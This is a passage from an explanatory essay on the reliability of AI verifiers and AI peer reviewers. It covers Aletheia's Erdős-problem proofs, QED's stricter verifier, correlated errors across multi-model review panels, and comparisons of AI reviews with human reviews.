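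Still, the developer may be right that several agents work better. GiveWell replied that it had since built its own multi-agent system, with agents that play different critics and a few quality-control stages. It said this system performs better than the original but gave no figures. A fair test would run both designs on the same model and have GiveWell's researchers rate the criticisms without knowing which design produced them.

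### Proofs that passed the system's own verifier

Mathematicians have measured how much expert judgement can differ from a system's own filter. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia on 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Aletheia writes a proof, checks it with a verifier that works in ordinary mathematical language, and revises it. It returned 212 solutions as potentially correct.

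Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them:

| Verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the proofs the verifier accepted, 31.5% were valid, and 6.5% also answered the question Erdős meant to ask.

The verifier may still have rejected most of the wrong proofs. If the other 488 attempts all ended in wrong proofs that it rejected, then it accepted 137 of 625 wrong proofs, a false-acceptance rate of about 22%. If the same verifier checked an author who is right 90% of the time, and passed every correct proof, nearly 98% of the proofs it accepted would be correct. On open problems, most proofs are wrong, so even a fairly low false-acceptance rate leaves more wrong proofs than right ones among those it accepts.

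The 50 proofs of the wrong statement failed for a different reason. Most often, Aletheia confused two valid meanings of a technical term because nobody had told it which conventions the database uses. In other cases, the website's wording or Erdős's original lacked a condition, which made the problem too easy. For problem 75, the database accurately copied Erdős's wording, which was flawed. Aletheia solved the problem as written, and only outside experts noticed that it was not the intended one. A formal proof checker wouldn't have caught the error either, because it only checks the proof against the statement it is given.

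A correct answer to the intended problem wasn't always new. Nine of the 13 solutions were already in the literature, and Feng and colleagues judged that none of the four new ones would merit a research paper on its own. At one point they had counted nine as new. Searching the literature took them longer than checking the proofs.

The expert verdicts are not perfectly reliable either. Most of the first graders weren't specialists in the field and worked quickly, so some of the 137 rejected proofs may have been sound. Four of the five mathematicians who graded the original solution to problem 1051 accepted it. The fifth objected to a step that cited "standard comparison theorems" without spelling them out, and the five still disagreed after discussing it. The experts who marked individual steps for the mathematics benchmarks had similar disagreements.

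### Stricter verifiers and later results

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better record for a different system. The system solved five of 18 research projects from mathematicians who knew of no solution. In the runs that used GPT-5.5 as verifier, it wrote 214 candidate proofs. The verifier accepted 17, and the mathematicians agreed with it every time.

The verifier works in a fresh context. It first compares the statement proved with the original problem word by word, and rejects the proof if anything has changed, such as an added assumption. It then opens each cited source to confirm that it contains the exact theorem the proof relies on. Only a proof that passes these and a few other structural checks goes on to step-by-step review. An and colleagues had found that a single agent asked to check everything at once missed critical problems.

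They removed some of these parts on two problems to see what would go wrong. Without the citation check, one proof relied on a theorem that appeared only in unpublished notes. The comparison of statements should catch an author that makes the problem easier without saying so, but it would not have helped with problem 75, where the original wording was flawed.

A perfect score on 17 proofs leaves a lot of uncertainty. If 16% of the verifier's acceptances were wrong in the long run, it would still get 17 out of 17 about 5% of the time. The proofs probably cover only a handful of problems, since the system solved just five projects. The verifier accepted only 8% of candidates, so it may also have rejected sound proofs, but An and colleagues don't report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound.

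In early trials, An and colleagues used the same model to write and check proofs in separate calls, and it often missed subtle flaws in its own work. The 214-proof test had a better result, though a single model again did both jobs. The improvement therefore can't come from using a verifier from a different model family, but the stricter procedure, a stronger model or both may explain it.

Aletheia has also done better since then. Liu reports that a majority of expert assessors accepted six of its solutions to the ten research problems in First Proof. This result can't be compared directly with the 6.5%, which is a share of accepted solutions to very different problems.

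Expert time is now the scarcer resource. According to Liu, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model, about half of them unverified. For ten other results, OpenAI published formal proofs in Lean, so experts don't have to check the steps.

### Eight reviewers worth fewer than three or four

If one reviewer isn't reliable enough, a designer might add others from different model families. Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested this on 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. Up to eight models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi, reviewed the papers. The researchers compared the results with the conferences' records at four stages: the independent reviews, the authors' rebuttal, the discussion and the final decision.

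Individual models' scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as closely as the humans' scores agreed with one another, and Kimi K3 did best. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans' errors.

A standard formula shows how correlation limits a panel. If every reviewer is equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*, the average of *n* scores is as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

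effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, eight reviewers are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and sixteen are equivalent to 2.9. Adding more reviewers can't raise this above 3.3. These figures are only an illustration, because Wei and colleagues compared the models with human reviewers, whose errors are also somewhat correlated.

The models also overlooked many of the same problems. Even with all eight reviews combined, they missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

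Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that after the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. A designer who saw only the final ratings could mistake this agreement for growing certainty. The unanimous confirmation of a false bug in OpenSSL by ten reviewers could mislead in the same way.

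Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models, prompts that pointed out missed weaknesses, and instructions not to conform. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

The shared errors carried over into the final decision. In a separate experiment, nine models each decided whether to accept a paper after reading its reviews. All nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of papers when they read reviews by models, and on 5.8% when they read the original human reviews. Part of this gap was to be expected, because the conference had used the same human reviews to make its decision.

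### Agreement with humans is not truth

All these figures use human reviews as the standard, and human reviewers can be wrong. The measure of missed weaknesses also leaves out valid points that only the models raised. Suppose human reviewers list ten weaknesses in a paper, of which eight are real. The models find six of the real ones, plus five other real weaknesses that no human noticed. The models have found 11 real weaknesses and the humans eight, but the models are scored as missing 40%, or four of the ten that the humans listed.

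The human reviews used as the standard may also be getting less independent of each other. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviews of the same paper increasingly make the same points, and that similar wording doesn't fully explain the increase. Reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written explain part of it, but the overlap also grew among reviews the detector didn't flag. If language models wrote some of the "human" reviews in the conference records, the difference between human and model panels may be larger than it appears.

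*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three models' ratings with a conference's decisions on a sample of 300 submissions. The models rated accepted papers above rejected ones, but their ratings did not reliably track the finer differences reflected in the decisions.

Wording can also sway AI reviewers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from these reviewers. In a multi-agent system, where a language model writes every draft, a reviewer might likewise rate a reasoning chain higher because it is fluently written.

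King and Worthington (2026) report a more favourable result in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They took reviews from a service that pays scholars to comment on colleagues' drafts, and had a Claude Opus model review the same papers. Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'* reports that GPT-5.5 compared the AI reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 papers and preferred the AI review every time. It also reports that three former journal editors judged ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review in 87% of cases.

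The editors' verdict is the better evidence, because a model judge may favour the way models write. But ten pairs is a small sample, and a review can impress an editor even if some of its criticisms are wrong. King and Worthington also cite two earlier comparisons with opposite results. For 119 articles in a medical journal, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from models rated the models' reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

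The results of King and Worthington are compatible with those of Wei and colleagues, because one AI review can be better than one human review even if the next seven AI reviews add little to it. A team that already has a strong AI reviewer may therefore learn more from one human expert than from several more models.
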